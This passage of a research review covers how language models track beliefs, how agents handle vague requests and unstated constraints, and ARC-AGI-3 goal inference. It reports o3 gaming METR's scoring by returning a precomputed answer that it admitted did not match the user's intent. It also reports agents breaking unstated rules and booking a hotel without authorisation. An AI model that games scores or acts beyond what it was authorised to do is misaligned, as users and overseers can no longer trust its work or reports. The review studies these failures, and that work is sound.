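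Similar swaps located the earlier steps. In one, the researchers swapped the IDs at the names and containers. This should leave the answer unchanged, because both copies would change together and still match. The answer should change only if they also hold the copies at the drinks fixed. The model behaved largely as predicted. Prakash and colleagues found the same steps in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

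Retrieval starts when the question names a character and an object, so a model may never retrieve a belief that the prompt does not ask about. This might help explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted behaviour much better once Gu and colleagues included its own answer about what the character knew in the prompt, but nobody has tested that explanation.

### When one character watches another

Some of the stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he should now believe that the cup contains coffee. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model handles this with a third lookback. It creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy there and passes another to the tokens that follow.

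The evidence comes from replacing activations in a story where Bob cannot see Carla with activations from one where he can. Replacing them only at the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to "coffee" in layers 10 to 23. Replacing them only at the question and answer worked after layer 31. In the layers between, neither replacement worked alone, but the two together did, as expected if the copies have to match.

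The model may retrieve Carla's ID in this step, which would let it use what Carla knows when answering a question about Bob, but this is less certain. Tests on two-character stories could not confirm or rule this out, and with three characters, none of the three models consistently answered the visibility questions correctly.

The prompt also made the task easier by specifying that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing, and that the model should answer "unknown" when a character has no belief. Nobody in the stories refills a container, so no character has a false belief. The model could therefore answer by tracking who did what, without separating belief from reality. Prakash and colleagues did find preliminary signs of the same steps in BigToM, a benchmark that includes false beliefs, but there the model encoded the information in different parts of its activations.

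### When a belief conflicts with the facts

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied stories in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. In models from three families, they found a "slot" that holds a colour and a "router" that determines whether a question gets the believed colour or the real one. A slot they located using questions about Anna's belief had 87% to 95% as much control over answers about reality. In one of the models, a probe at the colour words could tell perfectly whether a colour was believed or real, but the slot that controlled the answer did not carry that information.

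Next they copied the router's activations from a story about another object in a third colour. The answer switched between blue and red every time, never to the third colour. Interventions can mislead too, because a flexible search may find a component that can force an answer but that the model does not normally use. Steele and colleagues therefore also removed the router from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size left the answers intact. The team's companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends the account to fictional, counterfactual and past situations, so the mechanism does not seem to be specific to belief.

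Sahin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing beliefs and photographs with computer code. In Python, after `b = a.copy()`, b keeps its old contents when a changes, whereas after `b = a`, b changes too. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the same attention heads responded to an outdated belief and an outdated copy. The researchers then shifted the activity of 22 of these heads in the direction that distinguishes outdated from current information. On questions about beliefs, a direction calculated from code had 75% of the effect of one calculated from beliefs. Transfer from beliefs to code was weaker, at 36%.

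A memorised Sally-Anne plot would not explain this, since the Python code has no characters. The model seems to treat a false belief as one kind of outdated record. In people, by contrast, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no belief-specific mechanism in the models but acknowledge that one may exist.

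At first sight, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, found a part of a language model that tracks beliefs separately from facts. They had an AI research agent investigate Pythia-1B, a small model. In a typical prompt, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the question is either what James believes or where the final really is (New Jersey). Disabling one attention head cut accuracy on the belief questions from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the factual questions stayed at 71%. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on the factual questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 100%.

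However, the prompt states James's belief outright, while the true location has to come from the model's training. The heads may therefore separate information in the prompt from information learned in training. Replacing James with a misprinted poster would help distinguish these explanations. If the first head were just as important for reporting what is printed on the poster, it would not be specific to beliefs.

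### Do a few parameters hold the ability?

A model's parameters are numbers set during training that, unlike its activations, don't change with the text. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, estimated which parameters most affected performance on false-belief tasks, excluded those also important for ordinary text, and replaced the remaining ones in that group with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters could lower its score noticeably. On Kosinski's tasks, Llama-3-8B's average fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, while random changes had no such effect.

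The same changes also made models worse at repeating a passage and lowered most models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, so the results don't show that theory of mind resides in these parameters. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to rotary position encoding, which many models use to represent how far apart tokens are. Jamba, a model without it, did slightly better after the change. Lookbacks depend on finding the right earlier token, so this kind of damage could plausibly disrupt them, but the study did not test that.

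The results on individual tasks also do not look like a loss of false-belief reasoning. After the change, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 87.5% to 96% on stories with a misleading label but fell from 41% to 17% when the character had looked inside the container. This pattern would appear if the model had started answering as though people always believe labels. Wu and colleagues also tried a range of settings for each model and reported the most damaging one, which makes the effect look larger than it typically was.

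### Conversations, nested beliefs and reasoning models

The swaps are good evidence that some models do more than match surface patterns, at least in short stories that follow a template. In conversation, people seldom say who can see whom, and a person's beliefs may change several times. Sahin and colleagues did not test repeated changes, such as a character who sees an object move and later hears a false report that it is back in its old place.

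Language models can retrieve the wrong evidence when answering questions about nested beliefs. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake, that one event determines what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses stories in which each layer depends on a different event, and reports interventions on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. When these models answered wrongly, they had often retrieved the evidence for a shallower question, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. People and GPT-6 Sol also did far worse on the deeper questions, but outside researchers cannot inspect GPT-6 Sol's activations to see whether its errors have the same cause.

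Less is known about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model can write down that Sophie did not see the onion move and refer back to this later, so some of the belief tracking may happen in the text. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that, after training on theory of mind tasks, a model attended most to the sentences about Sophie leaving the room and Frank moving the onion as it reasoned. This does not show whether its answer depended on those sentences. Wu and colleagues' changes also lowered scores by 6 and 8 points in two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, but this reveals little about how those models reason.

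A more direct test would be to edit the note so that Sophie did see the onion move, while leaving the story unchanged. If the answer changed to the onion's new location, the model would be relying on its note. If the answer stayed the same, the model would probably be going back to the story, and researchers could look for lookbacks there.

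## Can AI systems work out what a vague request means?

A researcher chooses the right answer to every false-belief question in advance, but people who ask for help often don't know exactly what they want. A couple who ask an architect for a house may not have thought about materials or the number of floors, and they might be happy with any of several very different buildings.

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) asks whether AI could handle tasks such as designing a house. He lists six features of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite test for any proposed solution that can be applied mechanically. The others are, roughly, that the solver can represent all the possible states, moves and relevant knowledge, that this representation accurately predicts the real-world effects of actions, and that all this takes a practical amount of computation. An ill-structured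 problem lacks some of these features. Designing a house lacks nearly all of them, including the test, so the architect has to help decide what counts as a solution as well as find one.

Simon's architect divides the job into parts. Thinking about the heating, for example, brings to mind a required indoor temperature and the coldest weather to expect, and choosing a system then becomes a fairly well-structured problem. A later decision may break an earlier requirement that the architect has forgotten. Simon concluded that for such work AI needed only an ordinary problem solver connected to a large memory that keeps supplying new requirements and options, rather than a new kind of process.

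Language models arguably have such a memory, since they have learned a great deal about houses from text. But general knowledge of houses is not enough to determine what this couple wants. Simon also argued that problems become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. Benchmark writers usually do this preparation, so a high score may be weak evidence that a model could have done it.

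### Four kinds of gap

A manager who asks an assistant to clean up a sales spreadsheet before a meeting could leave four gaps in the request. The assistant may lack a fact, such as which exchange rate the company uses. The words may be ambiguous, since "clean up" could mean fixing the formatting or deleting duplicate rows. The manager may not have thought to mention a constraint, such as not overwriting the only copy of last year's figures. Finally, the manager may not have decided whether the meeting needs totals by region or by product.

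*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses a formal definition to separate missing facts from ambiguity. It treats a problem as a set of variables, some with known values, and constraints that connect them. The problem is underspecified if the known values and constraints do not determine the variable the user asked about. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, the number left is $y = x_0 - x_1$, with $x_1 = 1$. The question has only one meaning, but it cannot be answered until someone supplies $x_0$. An ambiguous question, however, may have an answer under each reading.

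The best response depends on what the request leaves unclear. An assistant can often look up a missing fact, and it can ask which of two meanings the manager intended. It can guard against violating unstated constraints by making a copy before changing anything. If the manager has not decided what they want, a direct question may only produce "I'm not sure", so two quick drafts might help more.

### When is a question worth asking?

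An assistant that is unsure between two readings can act on the likelier one or ask, much like the machine that had to decide whether to order the walker's lunch. Suppose that the likelier reading has probability p, a wrong guess costs L, and a question costs c but always settles the matter. Asking is better when its cost is lower than the expected loss from guessing:

$$c < (1 - p) \, L$$

A vague request might have two possible readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong guess and 1 for asking a question, choosing the more likely reading has an average penalty of 3, so the assistant should ask. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the average penalty for guessing falls to 0.5, so the assistant should act without asking. The two options are equally good when the more likely reading has a probability of 0.9.

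Some mistakes do more harm than others. If the assistant fixes the formatting when the manager wanted duplicates deleted, the manager can ask again, a loss of perhaps 2. Deleting rows that the manager needed might mean a loss of 50. An assistant that is 70% sure about the formatting should go ahead, because the expected loss is only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. It should ask before deleting rows even if it is 95% sure, because the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5.

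The value of a question also depends on the chance of getting a useful answer. In the original example, if the manager can settle the matter only half the time, asking adds a loss of 1 and leaves an expected loss of 1.5. The total of 2.5 is only slightly better than the expected loss of 3 from guessing. If the chance of a useful answer fell below a third, the assistant would do better to guess.

An agent's questions take time to read. The person also has to switch attention, the work stops until the reply arrives, and too many questions erode trust (Pu, Lee and colleagues, *LHAW*, 2026). Timing matters too. For example, a wrong exchange rate is easy to correct at first, but not after an agent has built ten charts on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that the main benchmarks for long tasks do not vary the point at which the agent asks.

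The calculation covers only the readings that the assistant has thought of. If the assistant has thought only of "delete the duplicates", it will act as if p were 1 and never ask for clarification, however harmful a mistake would be.

### How often models ask, and how much the answers help

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 500 real reports of software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing details such as error messages. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered an agent's questions from the full report.

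In one experiment, the agents received either the full or the shortened report and could ask questions about it. A good agent would ask about the shortened reports but not the full ones. The prompt either mentioned neutrally that the agents could ask questions or stressed that questions were critical to success.

| Model | Failed to ask about a shortened report (neutral → strong prompt) | Asked about a full report (neutral → strong prompt) |
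|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% → 18% | 8% → 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% → 10% | 0% → 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% → 6% | 46% → 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

Of these four, only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds when encouraged to ask. Llama mostly responded by asking about everything, and Qwen never asked. The figures may be somewhat unfair to careful agents, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns. An agent that read the code first and asked later would be counted as not asking.

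In another experiment, the prompt required the agents to ask about the shortened reports. All six models solved significantly more problems than they had from the shortened reports alone, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama reached 54% of its own. Qwen averaged six questions per problem and obtained more information than any other model, so its silence in the first experiment reflected a tendency not to ask rather than an inability to do so.

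Qwen asked more questions than Claude Sonnet 4 but did not make better use of the answers. Claude obtained nearly as much information with four questions because it explored the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. When the user told Qwen which files to change, it often searched for them anyway.

Pu and colleagues tested newer models on longer tasks that require an agent to choose and use software tools. They deleted one or two pieces of information from the instructions and let the agent question a simulated user. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed at least once in three attempts.

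| Model | One piece missing: no questions | One piece missing: questions allowed | Two pieces missing: no questions | Two pieces missing: questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |

All three models completed every task when the instructions were complete, but only because Pu and colleagues had excluded tasks these models could not do. They also chose half of the 100 shortened versions because agents had consistently failed them in trials, so the table exaggerates how much a typical omission hurts. The gains from asking are more informative. When they could ask questions, all three models did slightly better with two pieces missing than with one. A larger gap may be easier to notice, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. Across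 all their tests, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and Gemini models asked too few.

### Do they ask the right thing?

An agent may detect that information is missing without identifying what it is. QuestBench tests only whether a model can identify the missing information. Each problem lacks one fact, and the model has to pick from a list a question whose answer would make the problem solvable.

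OpenAI's o1-preview chose the correct option for 91% of school maths problems written in words and 98% of those written as equations. Its score fell to 50% on logic puzzles about the character of an imaginary person called Alice, and to 42% on planning problems with stacked blocks. The logic puzzles offered 38 options on average, so random guessing would have done far worse, but a simple program that searched up to five steps deep got 81% of them right.

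Li and colleagues checked whether the models were failing because the puzzles were too hard. GPT-4o solved at least one completed version of every logic puzzle, yet it picked a correct question only 27% of the time. The researchers conclude that being able to solve a problem may not be enough to identify what is missing from it. However, the completed puzzles had true-or-false answers, so a model could get many right by luck, which weakens this evidence. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

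Logic alone determines which questions are correct in a QuestBench problem, though there can be several. This approach suits missing facts but not personal preferences. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates users who need help planning a trip and reveal what they want gradually, often indirectly. A user who wants a direct flight might say that they have a packed schedule and like to minimise time in transit. The agent can question the user, search for options and recommend one for each part of the trip.

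Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model at drawing out the simulated user's preferences, and it obtained 26% of them by asking. The user volunteered another 8% when the conversation stalled. Only 24% of Claude Sonnet 4's messages to the user concerned a real preference, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did little better, at 28% and 29%. GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 0.33 out of 1.

When Qian and colleagues let the models recommend several options for each part of the trip and scored only the best one, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, again the highest, although it now learned only 15% of the preferences. Offering several options can partly replace asking questions, but the user then has to choose among them.

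UserBench is meant to model people who make a request before they have fully worked out their goals. But its simulated users have a complete set of preferences from the start and hold them back, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent can help someone decide what they want.

### Rules that nobody mentioned

An agent can ask what a vague word means, but nothing in the request alerts it to an unstated constraint. The agent has to think of the constraint itself or find it in its surroundings.

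*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 scenarios of this kind, built around the actions available on an iPhone. In one, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Each would hear only one channel of a stereo recording, and the phone's sound balance is set heavily to one side. The agent passes only if it connects the AirPods, switches to mono sound, centres the balance and makes sure the podcast is still playing.

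The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of scenarios, although it met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, but GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter looked at partial failures in which the agent could have found the information it needed, and found that agents often acted without checking things like calendars or current settings.

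These scores are not estimates of how often agents fail in daily life, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and because the agents could not ask questions. Two experts checked that each requirement could be discovered and matched common expectations, but no group of ordinary users took the test, so it is unclear how many people would remember the sound balance.

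*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared unstated constraints with other gaps in the same tasks. It used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or writing a report from a log. One version was complete. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models each ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

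| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered the agent's questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Clear goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Any goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Key context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
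| Clear constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Any mention of the constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal was missing. They finished just as often without the constraints but broke the rules nearly every time, which checking only for completed work would not have revealed.

The zero in the last row is partly due to the study's design. Huang and colleagues judged every run by the original constraints, including those the agent had no clear way of knowing. A new employee who had never been told that certain files were off limits might open them too, and the study did not test people for comparison. The row with unclear constraints is a fairer test because those instructions did mention restrictions, and agents still broke them in more than half of the runs.

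The last column is an estimate because nobody replied to the agents' questions. Whenever an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. This assumes that any question, even a poor one, would have brought back all the missing information, so the real gains would probably be smaller.

The estimates also roughly indicate how often agents asked. When the constraints were missing, no run succeeded without a question, so the whole 3.2-point gain must come from runs in which the agent asked. Since agents succeed about three-quarters of the time with full information, they must have asked in only about one run in twenty. The same reasoning suggests that they asked in around 30% of runs when the goal was missing. Agents notice that they do not know what to produce far more often than they check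 whether there is something they should not do.

Agents would do better with no goal than with an ambiguous one if their questions were answered. Pu and colleagues similarly observed that a vague phrase such as "the file" can lead an agent to guess wrongly with confidence, while a missing detail may prompt it to ask.

Agents asked questions in 26.6% of the underspecified runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

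Some limits on what an agent may do follow from the request itself. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, describes a user who asks for a comparison of three hotels and an agent that books one without authorisation. If the user had asked the agent to book the best-rated hotel within a budget, and it had done so without confirming the cancellation policy, its fault would have been skipping a step rather than taking an unauthorised action. An agent can make this distinction by checking whether the request covers the kind of action it is about to take, without guessing at anyone's hidden wishes.

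### Why training can discourage questions

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that this discourages models from asking questions because it mostly rewards each reply on its own. A finished draft looks more helpful than a question, even if the draft turns out to be wrong and the question would have led to a better one.

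In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code straight away, but the code also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The other reply first asks about the user's preferences. A judge that considers only the immediate reply rates the code higher. A check of whether the reply solves the task gives both zero, because the first reply's code is wrong and the second reply contains no code.

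Wu and colleagues instead reward a reply for how the whole conversation is likely to turn out:

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f} \left[ R^{*}(h, m, f \mid g) \right]$$

Here h is the conversation so far, m is the reply, f is a possible continuation and g is the user's goal. R* scores the full conversation by adding how well the final result meets the goal and how engaging a language model judges the exchange to be, then subtracting a penalty for length. $\mathbb{E}_f$ means the average over continuations. To estimate this average, a language model plays the user for the next few turns. In the word-splitting example, asking the question earns a clearly higher reward because the simulated user answers it and the next version of the code is right. The length penalty discourages the model from asking endlessly.

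Wu and colleagues used this reward to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. In simulated conversations, its success rate rose from 9.3% to 13.0% on programming tasks and from 11.0% to 16.5% on difficult maths problems. They then tested it on clear and ambiguous questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, while GPT-4o did so on 15.4%. But the trained model also asked more unnecessary questions, and the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%.

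Whether this is an improvement depends on how common ambiguity is and how bad each kind of mistake is. If asking an unnecessary clarifying question is as bad as failing to ask a needed one, the trained model is better only when more than about a third of the questions it receives are ambiguous. If failing to ask is ten times as bad, 5% is enough.

Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people to write a document, such as a blog post or a personal statement, with one of three assistants. Participants began with only a rough idea of what they wanted, so this study is closer to the case of the undecided manager than UserBench is. The trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time taken by 10.4% compared with the original Llama model. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". However, the study required at least eight turns of conversation,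 which may favour an assistant that holds longer conversations.

The third assistant was the original model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. People took longer with it than with the trained model, and one complained that it kept asking the same things. This result and Llama's behaviour in Ambig-SWE both suggest that telling a model to ask more does little to teach it when to ask.

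Later work has tried to make models' questions more useful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information most affect success on software tasks and trains models to ask about them. *InfoPO* (2026) introduces another training method. Some of its tests use simulated environments where most tasks begin with an underspecified request or a hidden rule, and the agent has at most 16 turns to gather information and finish the job. Both methods address a problem seen in Ambig-SWE, where collecting more answers did not improve Qwen's work.

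### Knowing what the user wants and doing something else

The failures described so far could all come from not understanding the request, but other failures have a different cause. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that leading models sometimes gamed the scoring of its tasks. In one case, o3 had to write a faster version of a program. Instead, it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. When METR asked whether this approach matched the user's intentions, o3 said it did not.

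The model could state what the user wanted, so a misunderstanding would not explain why it had done something else. It may have done so because training had rewarded high scores however the model obtained them. But o3 gave its answer after it had finished the work, so the answer does not prove that it was considering the user's wishes while it worked. It may have had the relevant knowledge without applying it, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often used what it knew about Mary and the moldy Pringles only after a reminder. The finding concerns models from early 2025 and does not show how often later ones behave this way.

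The rule-breaking in AM-Bench is more recent, but Huang and colleagues recorded what the agents did, not whether they would have recognised it as unwelcome. Asking the agents about each violation in a separate conversation would help to show which ones they recognise. An agent that sees nothing wrong with opening a private file needs better information or better judgement about what people expect. Asking the user for clarification would not help an agent that already knows the user would object, because it would learn nothing new.

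## Can AI systems find a goal that nobody has told them?

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out a goal when they have nobody to ask, unlike an assistant that can ask a person to clarify a vague request. The systems have to learn how to win by playing and watching what happens, as a child might after joining a playground game halfway through. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released the test in March 2026 as the third in the series that began with Chollet's paper on intelligence as efficient learning.

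*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test made up of simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player takes one action at a time and sees the result. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen explains what the keys do or how to win.

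The designers also tried to stop players from relying on what they had learned elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". The designers assumed only basic knowledge, such as that objects still exist when hidden and that some things act with a purpose. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both and still be less than half as long as two separate solutions.

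ARC Prize lists four abilities that the games require: exploration (acting to get information), modelling (working out what each action will do), goal-setting (identifying a state worth reaching), and planning and execution (getting there). One score covers all four, so a system with a low score may still have found the goal but planned badly.

### Working out how to win

In ls20, one of the public games, the screen shows a small block in a maze, a box with a pattern inside it and another pattern in the corner. A player might find the goal like this:

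1. Press each key once. Four of them move the block, and a bar shrinks as it moves, so moves are probably limited.
2. Steer the block to anything that looks unusual. When it touches one marked square, the pattern in the corner rotates.
3. Look for a reason why that might matter. The corner pattern has the same kind of shape as the one in the box, so perhaps the two have to match.
4. Test the idea by rotating the corner pattern until it matches and then moving the block into the box. The level ends and a new one begins.

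Steps 1 and 2 produce facts about the game. Step 3 produces a possible goal, which the player cannot confirm until the level ends. Even then, the goal may be slightly wrong. A player who had to touch the marked square only once might conclude that the aim is to touch the square and then go to the box. This would fail on a later level where the pattern needs several turns.

Early systems often went wrong at step 3. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that language models would mistake the game for a familiar one, such as Battleships or Pac-Man, and be unable to correct the error.

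A system can also win without any idea of the goal. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, random play has a 1 in 355 chance of completing the first level of the game ls20. First levels are tutorials and are deliberately easy. For later levels, ARC Prize limited the chance of success by random play to 1 in 10,000.

### Counting actions

To distinguish understanding from luck and persistence, ARC Prize scores each completed level by how many actions the agent took compared with people:

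$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game, and h is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed the level. If h is 10, an agent that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 40 scores about 6%. Every key press counts as an action, even an exploratory one, but thinking does not. The 1.15 limits how much an agent can gain by finding an unintended shortcut. In official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used 5h actions and gives it zero for the level.

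Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. Suppose an agent completes three levels. It takes as many actions as people do on the first, twice as many on the second and four times as many on the third. Its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%)/15, or about 11%. Perfect play on the same three levels would have earned 40%.

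When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test, it reported that humans scored 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. These figures measure different things. The human figure means that at least two of the ten testers completed every level of each game, while the AI figure also reflects efficiency. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

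### From below 1% to nearly 100%

ARC Prize held a preview contest in summer 2025 with three hidden games. The winning entry scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. It tried as many of those actions as it could and relied on chance to reach a win, so it did not need to infer a goal.

The language models tested in March 2026 did much worse, although on different games. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.4%), GPT-5.4 (0.2%) and Grok-4.20 (0.1%). A system could score 0.5% by matching people on the first level of four to six of the 55 games and completing nothing else. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%.

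Scores then rose quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives the September results, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that ARC Prize released on December 4. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets long.

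| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels, so it did not earn its score by trying everything. ARC Prize observed that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves.

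Much smaller systems also do well if their designers build them for these games. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 contest for such systems with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard using an open-weight model on a single graphics card with no internet connection. Its agents test ideas about a game's rules in short bursts of actions. They save the confirmed rules and the rejected ideas in files so they do not have to rediscover them. A person might follow a similar procedure in ls20, but the designers supplied this one to the agents.

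### The dispute over memory

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished the game Pokémon FireRed. Bigio and Sanders examined its attempts and attributed the low score to two features of ARC Prize's harness.

The first was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. In ls20, the record might show that the model had moved the block to the marked square, but not that it had done so to test whether the patterns should match.

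The second was that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold no more than 42 grids. One level of another public game, vc33, takes people about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished that level.

OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, one to keep its reasoning and the other to summarise old messages instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its models train with them and its products use them.

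In March, ARC Prize had given its reasons for using a plain harness. A harness can contain a lot of human insight about a particular set of games, in which case the score partly measures the people who built it. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. One harness, built at Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of the game tr87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that such help does not carry over reliably to new games, and that a generally intelligent system would not need it.

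This is a good argument against harnesses made for particular games, but OpenAI's settings contain no advice about games. They let the model remember its earlier thoughts, as every human tester could. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give people and machines the same conditions, but the plain harness did not give the model this memory.

The plain harness is also useful for comparing models. Every company's model gets the same minimal interface, so differences in score come from the models rather than from their makers' memory software. It also tests whether a model can tell what is worth writing down. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score under these conditions, which readers wouldn't know if ARC Prize published only results with each company's preferred settings. ARC Prize now reports both and says the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

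In the September results, performance depended heavily on memory. At "high" reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the standard harness, more effort raised the score from 38.6% at the medium setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, the score was already 98.4% at the medium setting. The low standard scores are therefore weak evidence of whether Astra can find a goal, since they mostly reflect how hard it is to pursue one while repeatedly forgetting one's reasons.

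### Why the games need to be secret

ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models, which means sending those games to the companies' servers under agreements not to keep the data. The other 55 are for its contest, and very few people have access to them.

In *Explore Before You Solve*, the independent researcher Liew (May 2026) argued that the public games cannot measure intelligent exploration, because trivial strategies reach a win in all 25. Liew found that a single blind action was enough in ten games, and one action repeated 50 to 200 times was enough in another eight.

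Many of these wins are not real. Liew found that in 18 of the games, a click without coordinates caused an error that the software reported as a win, and says this is not a legitimate solution. Some of the other wins are also doubtful. ARC Prize says every game has at least six levels, so a single action could not complete a game in normal play. Liew's winning strategy for ls20 was to press one key 129 times, which could not steer a block around a maze to two different places. If so many games were this easy, random play should have won some of them, but Liew's random player won none of the 25 with 200 actions each.

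Liew's conclusion that the hidden games are the real test is sound for a simpler reason, which is that anyone can study the public games and record the solutions. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, and it keeps public scores off its official leaderboard. OpenAI's 38.3% can therefore be compared with the 13.3% on the same games, but not with the official scores. It is unclear even which set is harder, because ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the hidden ones in March but as harder in its later testing policy.

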